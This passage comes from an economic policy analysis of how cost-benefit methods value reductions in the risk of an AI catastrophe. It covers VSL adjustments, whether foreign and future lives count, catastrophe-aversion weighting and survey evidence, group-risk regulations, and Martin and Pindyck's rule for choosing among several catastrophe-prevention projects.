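Some of these difficulties arise because the VSL measures wellbeing in money, which is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. A social welfare function ranks policies directly by people's wellbeing, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) compares the VSL with three such functions.

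A utilitarian function adds up everyone's expected wellbeing. Prioritarian functions give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. In the ex ante version, who counts as worse off depends on each person's expected wellbeing before anyone knows who will die, while in the ex post version it depends on how each life turns out.

| Method | Values the same risk reduction more for richer people | Values it more for people at higher risk | Gives extra weight to deaths that occur together |
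|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis with the VSL | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | Yes, but less strongly | No | No |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Depends on the weights | Yes | No |
| Ex post prioritarian | Depends on the weights | No | No |

Cost-benefit analysis favours richer people most strongly because it divides the wellbeing they gain from surviving by the low value a dollar has to them. Governments avoid the most unpopular consequences by using one average VSL for everyone. Adler and colleagues show that this practice generally ranks policies differently from the utilitarian function, and it also departs from strict cost-benefit analysis.

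When a programme lowers everyone's risk equally, the choice of method mainly affects who should pay. Suppose half the population earns $30,000 and half earns $120,000, and that VSLs are proportional to income and average $14.1 million. For a 1 in 10,000 reduction in the risk of death, each poorer person would be willing to pay up to $564 and each richer person up to $2,256, an average of $1,410. A programme that charged everyone $1,410 would just break even in a cost-benefit analysis. The benefit would be worth 1.9 percent of income to each person, but the charge would take 4.7 percent of a poorer person's income and 1.2 percent of a richer person's. If a dollar is worth four times as much to the poorer person, the programme lowers total wellbeing. Charging everyone 1.9 percent of income would leave both groups no worse off.

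All four methods add up one term per person, and that term depends only on the person's own wealth and risk, not on whether other people die at the same time. Replacing the VSL with one of these welfare functions would therefore not add a premium for mass death.

### The adjustments compared

Each row applies one adjustment to the worked example's $479 billion, before discounting.

| Adjustment | Direction | Adjusted benefit |
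|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay falls behind as the risk reduction grows | Down | $430–474 billion |
| Starting risk of 10 percent | Up | Up to $533 billion |
| Ten fewer years of life left when the danger arrives | Down | $360 billion |
| Double value for people under 18 | Up | $580 billion |
| 37 percent lower value for people over 65 | Down | $450 billion |
| Premium for dread | None or up | $479–960 billion, or more |
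| Ordinary income growth to 2035 | Up | $504–530 billion |
| AI doubles incomes before the danger arrives | Up | $680 billion–$1.9 trillion |
| AI brings great wealth only after the danger has passed, with θ at 2 | Up | Up to $560 billion |
| Loss to survivors | None, because nobody survives | $479 billion |
| Social welfare function | Either | Depends on who pays |

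## Whose lives count

The worked example counts only the 340 million people in the United States, although an AI catastrophe that killed all of them would probably kill people everywhere else too. A person has "standing" in a cost-benefit analysis if the analysis counts their gains and losses. Giving standing to everyone alive can multiply the benefit by 24, while the largest adjustment to the VSL multiplied it by about four.

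### The American rule on foreigners

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. Under OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), agencies still usually started with Americans, but they could include foreigners abroad in the main analysis in certain situations, for example when:

- effects on foreigners were a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate;
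- they were a useful stand-in for national interests, such as security and diplomacy;
- counting global effects might persuade other countries to regulate as well;
- the law required or supported a global calculation.

An AI safety rule could plausibly have met the second and third conditions. But OMB reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025). HHS lists that version as current guidance, next to its own 2021 supplement on effects abroad. An agency analysing the worked example today would therefore give $479 billion as the main benefit and could report foreign lives separately.

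The 2023 conditions mostly concerned American interests. In *Internationalizing Regulatory Review*, Chachko quotes Dan Farber's observation that the draft's international emphasis "is not pitched in equity terms".

The main precedent for counting foreigners is the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2021 a group of federal agencies recommended a global figure. OMB explained that the available models could not isolate harm to Americans without badly understating it, and that a global figure might encourage other countries to cut their own emissions. When the first Trump administration had counted only damage inside the United States, its estimate was about a seventh of the earlier global one. President Trump disbanded the group in January 2025 and withdrew its estimates.

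Shulman and Thornley cite this precedent in favour of counting foreign lives saved from catastrophe. Only part of its reasoning applies, because American deaths are easy to separate from foreign ones if the catastrophe kills everyone. The case for counting foreign lives therefore depends mostly on the argument from cooperation.

### What a foreign life is worth in the calculation

Most countries have few valuation studies of their own, or none. Analysts usually start from an American or other rich-country VSL and adjust it for income:

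foreign VSL = US VSL × (foreign income ÷ US income)^elasticity

The elasticity matters a lot between countries, though it hardly mattered for a decade of ordinary American growth. In a country where the average income is a tenth of the American level, the $14.1 million VSL falls to $4.5 million with an elasticity of 0.5, $1.4 million with 1, and about $450,000 with 1.5.

With an elasticity of 1, each country's total benefit is proportional to its GDP. The United States produces about 26 percent of the world's output at market exchange rates, so the world's benefit is $479 billion ÷ 0.26, or about $1.8 trillion. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries cuts the American share to about 15 percent, which raises the world total.

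| Who counts in the worked example | Lives saved in expectation | Average value per foreign life | Benefit before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US residents | 34,000 | Not counted | $479 billion |
| Everyone, with VSLs proportional to income at market exchange rates | 830,000 | $1.7 million | $1.8 trillion |
| Everyone, with VSLs proportional to income adjusted for local prices | 830,000 | $3.4 million | $3.2 trillion |
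| Everyone, at the US value | 830,000 | $14.1 million | $11.7 trillion |

The ethical objection to adjusting for income is that a death counts for less if the victim is poor. Suppose one programme lowers the risk of death for 340 million Americans by 1 in 10,000, and another does the same for 2 billion people who earn a twentieth as much. The second saves 200,000 lives in expectation, nearly six times as many as the first, but with an income elasticity of 1 it is worth $141 billion, less than a third of the first programme's value. Governments use one average VSL for all their own citizens, rich or poor. When contributors to a United Nations climate report adjusted the value of deaths for income in the 1990s, developing countries protested.

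The usual defence of using a lower VSL for poorer people is that a VSL measures what people would give up for safety, and poor people have more urgent uses for their money. The $11.7 trillion total assumes that everyone would pay $1,410 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is more than some people earn in a year. If those people had to pay that much, the programme would make them worse off. The defence would be much weaker if rich countries paid, because poor people would not have to give up food for safety.

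For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the objection affects the total less than it first appears to. Applying a single VSL of $2.2 million to every person on Earth, including Americans, also gives $1.8 trillion and treats all deaths alike. The remaining dispute is whether that single value should be based on the world's average willingness to pay or the American one. Income adjustment is a more serious problem when a government has to choose whom to protect, as it might with vaccines against an AI-designed virus.

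### Why countries spend too little on a shared risk

A country that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. In Shulman and Thornley's illustration, a $1 trillion measure lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious inputs, that reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would not pay for it alone, but a coalition that split the cost would gain. They give no figure for the other members, but if benefits are proportional to GDP, the whole world gains about $2.5 trillion, and a 26 percent American contribution would be $260 billion. The example depends on the low VSL. At the central HHS value, the reduction is worth $1.30 trillion to Americans, who would gain even if they paid the full cost.

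How far national budgets fall short depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the earlier example, where each $10 billion reduced risk by half as much as the previous $10 billion, the best budget for the United States was $60 billion. The best budget for the world, with VSLs proportional to income, is only $80 billion. On Ord's rough figures, Britain would get one twenty-fifth of the American benefit, so it would spend $10 billion if it acted alone and would have no reason to contribute once the United States had spent its $60 billion. If returns fell more slowly, so that every doubling of the budget removed the same amount of risk, the world's best budget would be nearly four times the American one.

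A government can signal that it will cooperate by counting foreign lives, but other governments may not follow. *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, a reviewer's assessment of OMB's draft, accepts that a global value could make international agreements more likely. But the reviewer wanted the main analysis to stay domestic, because the gains depend on uncertain negotiation and compliance. An analyst can include that uncertainty without giving foreigners standing. Suppose the United States had to pay $400 billion of the $1 trillion in advance, and the measure would achieve nothing unless other countries paid the rest. If success were worth $646 billion to Americans, they would gain on average only if the chance of the others paying was above 62 percent.

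A government that counts foreign benefits should also count foreign costs, as OMB required in 2023. Counting foreign costs makes little difference to a research programme that Americans pay for, but it matters for slowing AI down. In the earlier example, a year's delay had to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points to make up for the extra American deaths from disease. If delay caused deaths abroad at the same rate, counting foreigners would raise the costs and benefits of delay by the same proportion, and the threshold would stay at about 0.09 percentage points.

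### People who do not exist yet

Future people raise a harder problem because there could be so many of them. Some longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. If the analysis counts a trillion future people and values each life at $14.1 million without discounting, spending an entire year's US GDP would break even by lowering the risk of extinction by about 1 in 450,000. If it counts only living Americans, a reduction of about that size justifies spending $10 billion.

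Shulman and Thornley think this is why democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth extreme sacrifices by people alive now.
2. Governments could find ways to make those sacrifices. They could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. They could raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for it all.
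3. Voters would reject such a policy, so no democratic government could keep it in place.
4. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much, and voters would accept it.

Longtermists can dispute the first step. Shulman and Thornley note that not all longtermists accept the premise about overwhelming loss, and those who do need not support unlimited sacrifice. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that, even if there is a limit to what morality requires, society today is nowhere near it. A government could adopt that view and give future people great weight, but cap the spending at, say, 1 percent of GDP. Voters might accept the cap, but it would then determine the budget, and the cost-benefit calculation would only help officials divide it.

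The third step is probably right about the extreme policies, though opinion on extinction can change with what people are asked to consider. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share was 50 percent among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 percent among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These answers don't show whether respondents would accept higher taxes to prevent extinction.

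The fourth step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley argue that the best measures against existential risk already pass the ordinary test and that further spending brings steeply diminishing returns. This is true if each $10 billion achieves half as much as the last, because a $60 billion budget then removes more than 98 percent of the risk that any budget could. But with Jones's risk curve and consistent units, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies no spending in the central case, while a government that cared enough about future people would spend until it had removed nearly half the risk. So whether the two policies remove almost the same amount of risk depends on the returns to spending, and there is very little evidence about those returns.

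Some longtermists might support cost-benefit analysis in public and lobby privately for governments to do more than it justifies. Shulman and Thornley reject this, partly because they think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. They add that people may worry about longtermists going too far, which may marginalise longtermism and leave both present and future generations worse off.

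### A limited weight for the future

A government can also give future people some weight without letting them dominate the analysis. Jones does this by adding one future generation the same size as the present population. He values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, because a newborn has roughly twice as long to live. This roughly triples the value of survival. In his central case, the best share of GDP to spend rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. Spending rises by less than the value of survival because each further dollar removes less risk, and giving it up hurts people more as their consumption falls. Across his simulations, the average best share rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of simulations in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33.1 to 15 percent.

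These figures have the same unit mismatch as the rest of Jones's results, but correcting it makes the future matter more to the conclusion. With consistent units, adding his future generation raises the best annual budget in the central case from zero to between about 3 and 5 percent of GDP, depending on whether his reduction for the ten-year wait also applies to future lives.

Jones picked the size of his future population for illustration, and nobody can ask future people what they would pay.

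### Paying for moral commitments

Altruistic willingness to pay is the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including commitments to future generations, foreigners, animals and the natural world. In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that agencies should count it. According to Shulman and Thornley, Posner and Sunstein hold that people are worse off when a government compromises something they care about morally, and that willingness to pay is the best measure of that loss.

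American agencies have previously considered what people would pay for benefits they do not use themselves. When the Justice Department wrote rules on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do, and noted that even pennies per person would justify the rules. In 1989 an appeals court struck down an Interior Department method for measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on simply knowing that wilderness exists.

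The main objection to counting altruism is that it can count the same benefit twice. Suppose Anna and Ben would each pay $100 for their own safety, but a programme to provide it costs each of them $110, so it fails the test. If each also values the other's gains at 20 cents on the dollar, adding $20 apiece raises the benefits to $240 against costs of $220, and the programme seems to pass. But each also cares about the $110 the other has to pay, which raises the costs by $44 to $264. The programme fails again, as it should, since it makes both of them worse off.

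Shulman and Thornley accept this reasoning but reply that it does not apply to future generations, who receive the benefit without sharing the cost. This holds if people alive now pay. But if the government borrows the money, or safety rules slow growth for decades, future people bear some of the cost and the objection partly applies to them too.

A second objection is that governments should leave people's moral commitments to charities. Shulman and Thornley answer that many people will contribute only if others do too, and that charities, unlike governments, can't ensure that others will.

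They want to use this money for "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save too few living people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if 330 million Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges.

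The same method could cover foreigners. In the table, counting foreign lives at market exchange rates adds about $1.36 trillion to the worked example. To match that, Americans would have to be willing to pay $4,000 each to protect people abroad, nearly three times the $1,410 they would pay to protect themselves.

Jones's "modest" concern for the future is also large by this standard, adding $959 billion in the worked example, or about $2,820 per American. Shulman and Thornley's $5 is an assumption too, and a survey might not improve on it much, because people already respond too weakly to the size of a risk to their own lives. They might offer $5 for a refuge whether its chance of saving civilisation was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

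## Whether many deaths at once should count for more

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes. A road safety programme would prevent 34,000 deaths in separate crashes. The AI programme in the worked example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving all 340 million Americans. Both save 34,000 lives in expectation, so standard cost-benefit analysis values each programme at $479 billion before discounting. Someone who would pay more for the AI programme may be showing catastrophe aversion, giving more weight to deaths that occur together in one event than to the same number of separate deaths.

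Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion by comparing risks that have the same expected number of deaths but differ in how widely the possible death tolls spread around that number. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the narrower spread, and a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the wider one.

Whether it is worse for people to die together depends partly on how their deaths affect the survivors. The US president and vice president do not fly together. If any flight crashes with probability p, sharing a plane gives a probability p that both die. Flying separately cuts this to p², but nearly doubles the chance that at least one dies. Expected deaths are the same either way, and separate flights make sense because the country needs one of them alive. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice to a family of four choosing among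 four planes, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is one in four however they divide up. But if they take a plane each, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn, so he thought they should fly together.

### Weighting an event by its size

Analysts usually model catastrophe aversion by raising the number of deaths in an event, N, to a power α:

weight of the event = N^α

weight of each death = N^(α − 1)

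If α is 1, every death counts equally. If α is above 1, each death counts for more in a larger event. One proposal is to multiply the weighted number of deaths by the VSL, which gives these results for the worked example:

| α | Weight of each death when 340 million die | Benefit before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.04 | $21 billion |
| 1 | 1 | $479 billion |
| 1.1 | 7.1 | $3.4 trillion |
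| 1.2 | 51 | $24 trillion |
| 1.5 | 18,000 | $8.8 quadrillion |

When so many people die, a change of only 0.035 in α doubles or halves the result, and nobody can measure a moral attitude that precisely. At an α of 1.2, reducing the risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth about $72,000 per American. Most people could not pay that, so the figure no longer measures willingness to pay.

The result also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose an AI-designed virus killed the same 340 million people in 1,000 equal outbreaks. If each outbreak is a separate event, the weight at an α of 1.1 falls from 7.1 to 3.6. If the weight is instead based on all deaths worldwide, while the total still includes only American deaths, it rises to 9.8.

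Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject any formula based only on the number of deaths, arguing that an accident also matters for what it signals about future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, so such a formula gives it no weight, yet it led to much stricter regulation of American reactors. A small AI disaster could matter in the same way. But this argument gives no reason for a premium on extinction, because nobody would survive to act on the signal.

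### Why fairness can conflict with avoiding catastrophes

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a preference for spreading risk fairly conflicts with catastrophe aversion. The conflict already appears with two people who face independent risks of death, p and q:

chance that nobody dies = 1 − (p + q) + pq

chance that exactly one dies = (p + q) − 2pq

chance that both die = pq

Expected deaths are p + q. If that total is fixed, the chance that both people die, pq, is largest when their risks are equal. Sharing the risk more fairly therefore makes it more likely that both die, and also more likely that neither does.

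Suppose a government must choose between certain death for one of two people and an independent 50 percent risk of death for each. Most ideas of fairness favour sharing the risk, but doing so creates a 25 percent chance that both die. With an α of 1.2, the certain death has a weight of 1 and the shared risk has an expected weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2^1.2, or about 1.07, so a government using this weight would choose the certain death.

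The proof assumes the risks are independent, so it has little bearing on an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. Preventing that catastrophe lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, without shifting risk from some people to others.

Another kind of fairness is equality of outcomes. Rheinberger and Treich point out that outcomes are most equal when either nobody dies or everybody does. A government that cared only about equal outcomes would prefer a 1 percent chance of extinction to the certain loss of 1 percent of the population. This seems a good reason not to apply this kind of fairness to extinction.

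Catastrophe aversion can also override what everyone affected wants. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether two people both live or both die. For $1 each, the government could change the rules so that exactly one of them dies, chosen at random. Each would still have a 50 percent chance of dying, so neither would pay if they cared only about their own survival. A sufficiently catastrophe-averse government would make the change and charge them anyway.

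Adler and colleagues show that a welfare function can count many deaths at once for more if the analyst adds up everyone's wellbeing in each possible outcome and then gives extra weight to outcomes with a low total. But then the value of saving one person depends on how many other people die, even if the policy does nothing for them. In an analysis based on willingness to pay, any premium for mass death has to come from people's concern for others or for society, which researchers can ask them about.

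### What people prefer in surveys

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground paid for research on how much its passengers valued safety. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Jones-Lee and Loomes concluded that the possibility of large accidents gave no reason to value safety more highly on the Underground than on the roads.

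In that study, 222 people in focus groups considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent thought they were and 67 percent disagreed. The participants also considered whether the Underground should spend a fixed sum on preventing large accidents or small ones, if either choice would save the same number of lives. Twenty-three percent chose large accidents, 46 percent chose small ones and 31 percent had no preference.

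The researchers then asked how many deaths each option would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. On average, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that a better way of averaging the answers later lowered this to 0.79. The old method could produce a premium even when people's preferences balanced out. If one person values preventing a death in a large accident twice as much as in a small one, and another values it half as much, their average ratio is 1.25, which suggests a premium for large accidents. Comparing small accidents with large ones instead also gives 1.25, which suggests a premium for small accidents.

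Some respondents doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, because the causes are unusual and hard to predict. Because this doubt is about effectiveness, the study may understate how much people would value a measure they were sure would work. People would probably have the same doubt about AI safety spending.

A train crash at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31 people soon after researchers had surveyed attitudes to rail safety. In a follow-up study, 23 percent of respondents wanted to put rail ahead of road safety because of large accidents, up from 20 percent before the crash. In two 2006 surveys, nearly 3,000 respondents in total valued preventing a death in a large rail accident at 1.11 to 1.18 times the value of preventing a death in a single-fatality accident. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, report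 that people did not value preventing deaths in multiple-fatality accidents significantly more.

Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list from the wider literature, 13 also show catastrophe acceptance, 3 show aversion and 3 are mixed. In one study of several hundred students, over 70 percent preferred reducing the number of single-death accidents to reducing the number of accidents that killed 300, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10 percent.

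Some of this apparent acceptance is a preference for fairness. One experiment described 100 islanders threatened by a disease and a limited supply of serum. Participants could give everyone a low dose, leaving each islander with a 10 percent risk of death, or give half the islanders a double dose, leaving that half with a 5 percent risk and the rest with a 15 percent risk. Both plans led to 10 expected deaths. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. That option is more catastrophic by the formal definition because it spreads the possible death tolls slightly more widely. But participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views about which plan was fairer, so the result is weak evidence of their attitude to disasters.

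Small changes in the wording of a question can also reverse people's answers. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants could save 200 of them for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the wording emphasised lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option, but only 22 percent did when it emphasised deaths. In a later version that gave both descriptions, 43 percent chose the certain option.

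There is some evidence of catastrophe aversion. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others or let each of the 100 face an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. The sacrifice was approved by 100 of them, but in a later replication 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk. A small study of 22 senior French officials found strong catastrophe aversion, though the officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

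The most relevant finding for AI comes from a survey about electricity generation that described nuclear accidents killing 4,000 to 20,000 people. Respondents paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the probability of an accident, and their answers implied catastrophe aversion. A survey about road accidents found the opposite, with an estimated α of 0.84. Nuclear accidents are rare and beyond an individual's control, as an AI catastrophe would be, so the results may differ because people dread that particular danger. Dread would call for a different adjustment to the VSL than catastrophe aversion would.

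Nearly all these surveys are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. Applying the road survey's α of 0.84 to 340 million deaths would divide the value of each by about 23, which is no more credible than multiplying it by 50. But the surveys undermine the general claim that the public wants regulators to pay extra to prevent mass deaths.

### Official limits on group risk

Some safety rules nevertheless treat large accidents more strictly. A regulator can draw a line on a graph with logarithmic axes to show the highest tolerable yearly chance of an accident killing at least N people. If the line has a downward slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. A slope above 1 is a form of catastrophe aversion. With a slope of 2, for example, the larger accident has to be a hundred times rarer.

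Dutch authorities use the idea when they decide what people may build near chemical plants and other hazardous sites. Provincial rules in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2023), the website for Dutch official publications, define group risk as the chance that an accident directly kills ten or more people. Officials compare this chance with a reference point called the "orientation value". According to *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, a guide by the law firm Stibbe, the law sets no fixed standard for group risk, but authorities must take it into account.

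In January 2024, a new planning law shifted the emphasis to areas around a site that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, describes these areas as a replacement for the group risk test. But the province of South Holland still expects officials to justify a raised group risk inside such areas, according to its *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024).

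Britain has applied a premium more directly. From 1994, British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million if the danger affected many people who had little or no control over it, or if the risk was already high. That was 2.8 times the value it used for accidents such as a single passenger's fall from a platform. The higher figure was based on the judgement of experienced decision-makers and covered dread, blame and lack of control as well as the number of deaths. The rail industry dropped the premium in 2003, after research found little public support for valuing deaths in large accidents more highly.

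A related rule limits how far costs may exceed benefits. Under British law, railways are expected to make a safety improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A rule of thumb from the railway inspectorate allows costs of 1 to 2 times the benefits when each person's risk is low and there is no wider harm to society, and 3 times when there is wider harm. This implies a multiplier of 1.5 to 3 for social harm. If this rule for train crashes also applied to a catastrophe that ended the country, it would raise the worked example to between $720 billion and $1.4 trillion.

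Limits on group risk are even harder to extend to AI. Suppose a rule with a slope of 2 allows accidents that kill ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years. Extended to 340 million deaths, it would allow a catastrophe only once in about 10^20 years. With a slope of 1, the limit would be once in 3.4 trillion years. Any measurable risk from AI would break both limits, so they could not help a government choose between a $10 billion programme and a $100 billion one. Rheinberger and Treich also find that such limits lack a good theoretical basis.

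### Social collapse, extinction and unknown probabilities

There are three other reasons to give a catastrophe extra weight, and none requires the view that deaths are worse when they occur together.

A large disaster can destroy hospitals, courts, food supplies and other systems that survivors need, and more people would die as a result. Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. An analyst can count the later deaths and losses directly, and they have an upper limit. If a catastrophe kills five in nine Americans, as Shulman and Thornley assume, the later deaths of all the others would multiply the total by only 1.8. If it kills everyone at once, there are no later losses to add. Later losses could matter far more in a disaster that kills 1 percent of the population, because the harm to the other 99 percent could be many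 times larger than the initial loss.

Human extinction might also be worse than the sum of everyone's deaths, a possibility that Lashkari raised in his discussion of Jones's model. People may care whether languages, art and science continue, apart from the value of future people's lives. Power weighting cannot represent this loss. At an α of 1.2, killing everyone is only about 1.2 percent worse than killing 99 percent of people, even though humanity could recover only if some people survived. An analyst should instead add a separate amount for extinction.

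It is hard to say how large that amount should be. Richard Posner used $50,000 per life in his asteroid calculation but $28 million, 560 times as much, in another estimate of the cost of extinction, to reflect its horror. Surveys could ask what people would pay to protect humanity beyond what they would pay for their own safety. An average of $100 for the worked example's 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk would add $34 billion to the benefit. The average would have to be $1,410 to double the benefit.

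The remaining reason is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Lashkari shows how a government could include it by judging each policy under the worst probability of catastrophe it finds plausible, then choosing the policy that does best. Suppose officials' best guess is that the risk is 1 percent, but they think it could be as high as 3 percent, and a programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. Using the worst case triples the programme's benefit, from $479 billion to about $1.4 trillion.

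But if officials think the programme might have no effect, the worst case if they fund it is a 3 percent risk and a wasted budget, so under the same rule they should spend nothing. People don't consistently dislike ambiguity either. In experiments reviewed by Rheinberger and Treich, people often preferred unknown probabilities when they faced losses or unlikely events.

### When a premium would change the decision

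A premium makes little practical difference to the case for a $10 billion research programme. At a 3 percent discount rate, the programme breaks even without the premium if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 360,000. An α of 1.1 would reduce the required change to about 1 in 2.6 million. Someone who thinks the programme is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it would still have no reason to fund it, because the premium multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

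A premium matters more when preventing a catastrophe would itself cause deaths. In the earlier example, a year's delay in AI had to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points to offset 300,000 extra deaths from disease. The premium would apply only to the deaths in the catastrophe, because the deaths from disease would happen separately. With an α of 1.1, the required reduction falls to about 0.012 percentage points, and with 1.2 it falls to less than 0.002. A government could therefore justify a delay expected to cause far more deaths than it prevented, using an exponent that nobody has measured for events of this size.

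An agency would do better to leave α at 1, count any losses to survivors directly, and show separately how much people would have to value humanity's survival to change the result. The value people place on humanity's survival is the strongest reason for a premium when an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, but no reliable estimate of it exists yet. For a smaller disaster, the British factor of up to 3 could serve as a rough sensitivity test, provided the analysis has not already counted survivors' losses.

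## Why large catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Cost-benefit analysis normally treats a project as too small to change anything else. A road barrier costs each taxpayer a fraction of a cent, so people value their next dollar as much after paying for it as before. A programme that takes a tenth of national income makes everyone noticeably poorer, so they value each remaining dollar more. Preventing a disaster also makes the future richer or longer, which changes the value of preventing the next one. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government facing several large threats can therefore go wrong by funding every project whose benefits exceed its costs when assessed alone.

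### Two projects that each pass

In their simplest case, two disasters will certainly strike at a future date unless the government prevents them, and each would halve consumption. If consumption today is 1, later consumption, before the cost of prevention, is 1 if the government prevents both, 1/2 if it prevents one, and 1/4 if it prevents neither. Wellbeing at each date is −1 ÷ consumption, so halving a person's consumption makes the next dollar four times as valuable, as in Jones's model. Preventing either disaster costs 35 percent of consumption at each date.

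With no prevention, total wellbeing is −1 − 4 = −5. If people gave up 40 percent of consumption to prevent one disaster, wellbeing would be (−1 − 2) ÷ 0.6, which is also −5. They would therefore pay up to 40 percent. The cost is only 35 percent, so each project passes when assessed alone, but the government should not do both:

| Choice | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5 |
| Prevent one | −3 ÷ 0.65 = −4.62 |
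| Prevent both | −2 ÷ 0.65² = −4.73 |

Once the government has prevented one of two disasters, people can expect to be less poor in the future, so extra consumption then matters less to them. They would give up only a third of what they have left to prevent the other disaster, which is less than the 35 percent it costs. To prevent both, they would pay 60 percent of their consumption, rather than the 80 percent found by adding the 40 percent they would pay to prevent each one alone. Conversely, if the second disaster is not prevented, preventing the first is worth 40 percent of consumption instead of 33 percent, an effect called background risk.

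### The rule for choosing

In the full model, several kinds of catastrophe strike at random, at known average rates, and can recur. Each strike permanently lowers consumption by some percentage. For each kind, w is the largest share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate it, and τ is the share it would actually cost. Martin and Pindyck convert both into wellbeing:

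benefit B = (1 − w)^(1 − θ) − 1

cost K = (1 − τ)^(1 − θ) − 1

As before, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value, and Martin and Pindyck generally assume it is above 1. The government should choose the group of projects with the highest score:

score = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) ÷ [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

Doing nothing has a score of 1. Benefits (B) add while costs (K) multiply, so an extra project is worthwhile only if its B ÷ K is greater than 1 plus the combined B of the projects already chosen.

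Suppose θ is 2 and there are three threats, one large and two smaller. Eliminating the large one costs 33 percent of consumption and is worth 50 percent. Eliminating either smaller one costs 20 percent and is worth 37.5 percent.

| Projects | Score |
|---|---|
| One smaller | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28 |
| Large only | 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 = 1.37 |
| Large and one smaller | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 = 1.39 |
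| Both smaller | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 = 1.41 |

The government's best choice is to leave the large threat alone. An official who started with the best single project and kept adding others as long as each one helped would instead end up with the large project and one smaller one. In general, the only sure way to find the best set of projects is to check every combination.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real threats, using cost and frequency figures they call rough. All the numbers below are shares of consumption given up permanently.

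| Threat | Cost | Worth if θ = 2 | Prevent? | Worth if θ = 4 | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

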